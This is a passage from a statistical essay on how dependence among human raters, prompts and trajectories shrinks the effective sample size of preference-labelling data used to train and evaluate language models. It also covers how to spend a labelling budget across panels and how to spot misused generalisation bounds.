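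For an AI judge of the same videos, Inbasekar and colleagues resampled the 50 prompts instead, and the intervals were about three times as wide. The AI judge supplied only 750 outcomes, which alone would make the intervals about 1.9 times as wide. Dependence within prompts probably explains some of the remaining difference, because the 15 outcomes for each prompt all come from the same six scores.

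A much larger example is the French government's Compar:IA website, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) resampled 137,293 votes as if they were independent, then resampled whole calendar weeks. Resampling by week widened the interval for the link between bold text and winning from 16.0–22.4 per cent to 15.2–23.6 per cent, as if the variance were about 1.7 times as large. With length and language in the model, the interval for bold text hardly changed.

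Grouping the data by week can't replace grouping by user, because one person may return over many weeks. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for this, because the published data contain no user identifiers. The data could come from a few thousand frequent visitors or from 137,293 separate people, and these two cases would need very different intervals.

### Workloads in published datasets

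The annotator workloads that publishers do report vary widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each. The typical annotator had 26 conversations with language models, but the busiest had 249. At ρ = 0.03, a typical annotator's 67 comparisons count as about 22 independent ones for the variance.

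*LIVS* (2025), a dataset of judgements about images of public spaces, is at the other extreme, with 35,510 comparisons from 18 participants. If ρ = 0.03 and workloads were equal, these would give the same variance as about 590 independent comparisons, as would the 5,000 comparisons in the running example. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same participants could not raise this effective sample size above 600.

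Even the number of raters can overstate how much independent data there is. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described a core group of about 30 workers, of whom roughly half usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the group's comparisons in a given week. If the work was split equally within each half, the 30 workers are equivalent to 20 to 22 equally active raters. The researchers also talked to these workers every day in a shared chat channel and discussed difficult cases with the group. That may well have improved the labels, but it also makes the raters depend on each other, and the rater-level guarantees assume they are independent.

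There is no accepted minimum panel size. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists how many people are needed to represent a population as an open question. Another is whether repetitive labelling changes people's preferences. If it does, long shifts would make a rater's labels less representative as well as more dependent.

### Spending a labelling budget

With ρ = 0.03, 5,000 labels from 20 raters count as about 590 independent labels for the variance of a fixed model's average loss. The same number from 200 raters who give 25 each counts as about 2,900. Spreading the labels over more raters also makes this count less sensitive to ρ in relative terms. If ρ were 0.08, the figures would be about 240 and 1,710.

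New raters cost money to recruit and train, so the best panel is not always the largest. If raters share no trajectories, the number of labels per rater that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

m = √((cost of recruiting a rater/cost of a label) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If recruiting and training one rater costs as much as 20 labels, the formula gives 25 labels per rater. Each annotator in the story study earned 100 dollars for 60 pairs, or 1.67 dollars a pair. At that price, recruiting and training a rater would cost about 33 dollars. The table compares four panels that all cost as much as 20 raters with 250 labels each.

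| Raters | Labels each | Total labels | Effective sample size for the variance | Hoeffding margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 590 | 0.274 |
| 60 | 70 | 4,200 | 1,370 | 0.158 |
| 120 | 25 | 3,000 | 1,740 | 0.112 |
| 216 | 5 | 1,080 | 960 | 0.083 |

The panel of 120 nearly triples the effective sample size with 2,000 fewer labels. The panel of 216 estimates the average less precisely but has a smaller Hoeffding margin, because that margin depends only on the number of raters. A laboratory must therefore choose between a guarantee that holds for any population of raters and the best estimate under an assumed ρ.

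A pilot study can be used to estimate ρ. If the true ρ is 0.03, a pilot with 40 raters and 25 labels each gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.015, which is precise enough to choose between panels of 20 and 200. It may not be precise enough when groups are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated the correlation within 14 subject categories of a 12,032-question test. For one pair of language models, the correlation was only 0.0002, but with about 860 questions per category it multiplied the variance by 1.19, with a bootstrap interval of 1.00 to 1.64.

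#### Trajectories and rounds

A larger panel can easily use the same rounds as the running example. Each round still uses all 500 trajectories once, but ten raters split its 250 pairs at random. No rater sees a trajectory twice, and every trajectory gets the same number of comparisons.

Shared trajectories then become the larger problem. If comparisons that share a trajectory also have a correlation of 0.03, moving from 20 raters to 200 raises the effective sample size for the variance from 520 to about 1,750. Using 2,500 trajectories in four rounds, instead of 500 in 20, would raise it to about 2,630 with the same number of labels.

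#### Repeated pairs

A second label on the same pair usually improves the fit less than a label on a new pair, because it brings no new trajectory. Its main value is in measuring disagreement. If two randomly chosen raters agree on a pair with average probability a, no model that ignores who is answering can predict single labels with an accuracy above

½ + ½√(2a − 1).

Ouyang and colleagues' training raters agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy is about 84 per cent. In the video study, agreement was 66.9 per cent and the ceiling is 79 per cent. For overall preference in the story study, agreement was 51.9 per cent and the ceiling is 60 per cent. An accuracy of 58 per cent would therefore be poor for Ouyang and colleagues' raters but close to the best possible for overall preference in the story study.

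Many datasets have too few repeats for this calculation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison, and only a small subset of one of its four datasets had them. The MultiPref data used in *ResponseRank* have four annotations per pair, which lets that method treat agreement as a sign of a strong preference. As a compromise, a laboratory can have two raters label each of 250 pairs, which is enough to estimate agreement to within about 6 percentage points.

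The two labels should come from different people, because asking the same person twice mainly measures that person's consistency or memory. In the video study, one annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7 per cent of the time, far above the agreement between annotators.

### Signs of a misused bound

The easiest warning sign to spot is a sample size given as a number of labels, with no mention of raters, prompts or trajectories. The count may include pairs extracted from rankings, or labels that software inferred from other labels. If the publisher has removed rater identifiers, nobody else can check how much the result depends on a few people.

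Another sign is a margin for one fixed model, such as the 0.023 in the running example, applied to a model that the analyst fitted to the same data.

Data from held-out raters can contradict a bound. Suppose the training loss is 0.60 and the independent-data formula gives a risk of at most 0.651. If 400 new raters, each with their own trajectories, give an average loss of 0.72, the risk is at least 0.659 with 95 per cent confidence. Either one of these two bounds has failed by chance, for which each allows a 5 per cent probability, or an assumption behind the claimed bound is false. A held-out loss of 0.62 would not validate the formula, because a bound based on false assumptions can still exceed the true risk on a particular dataset.
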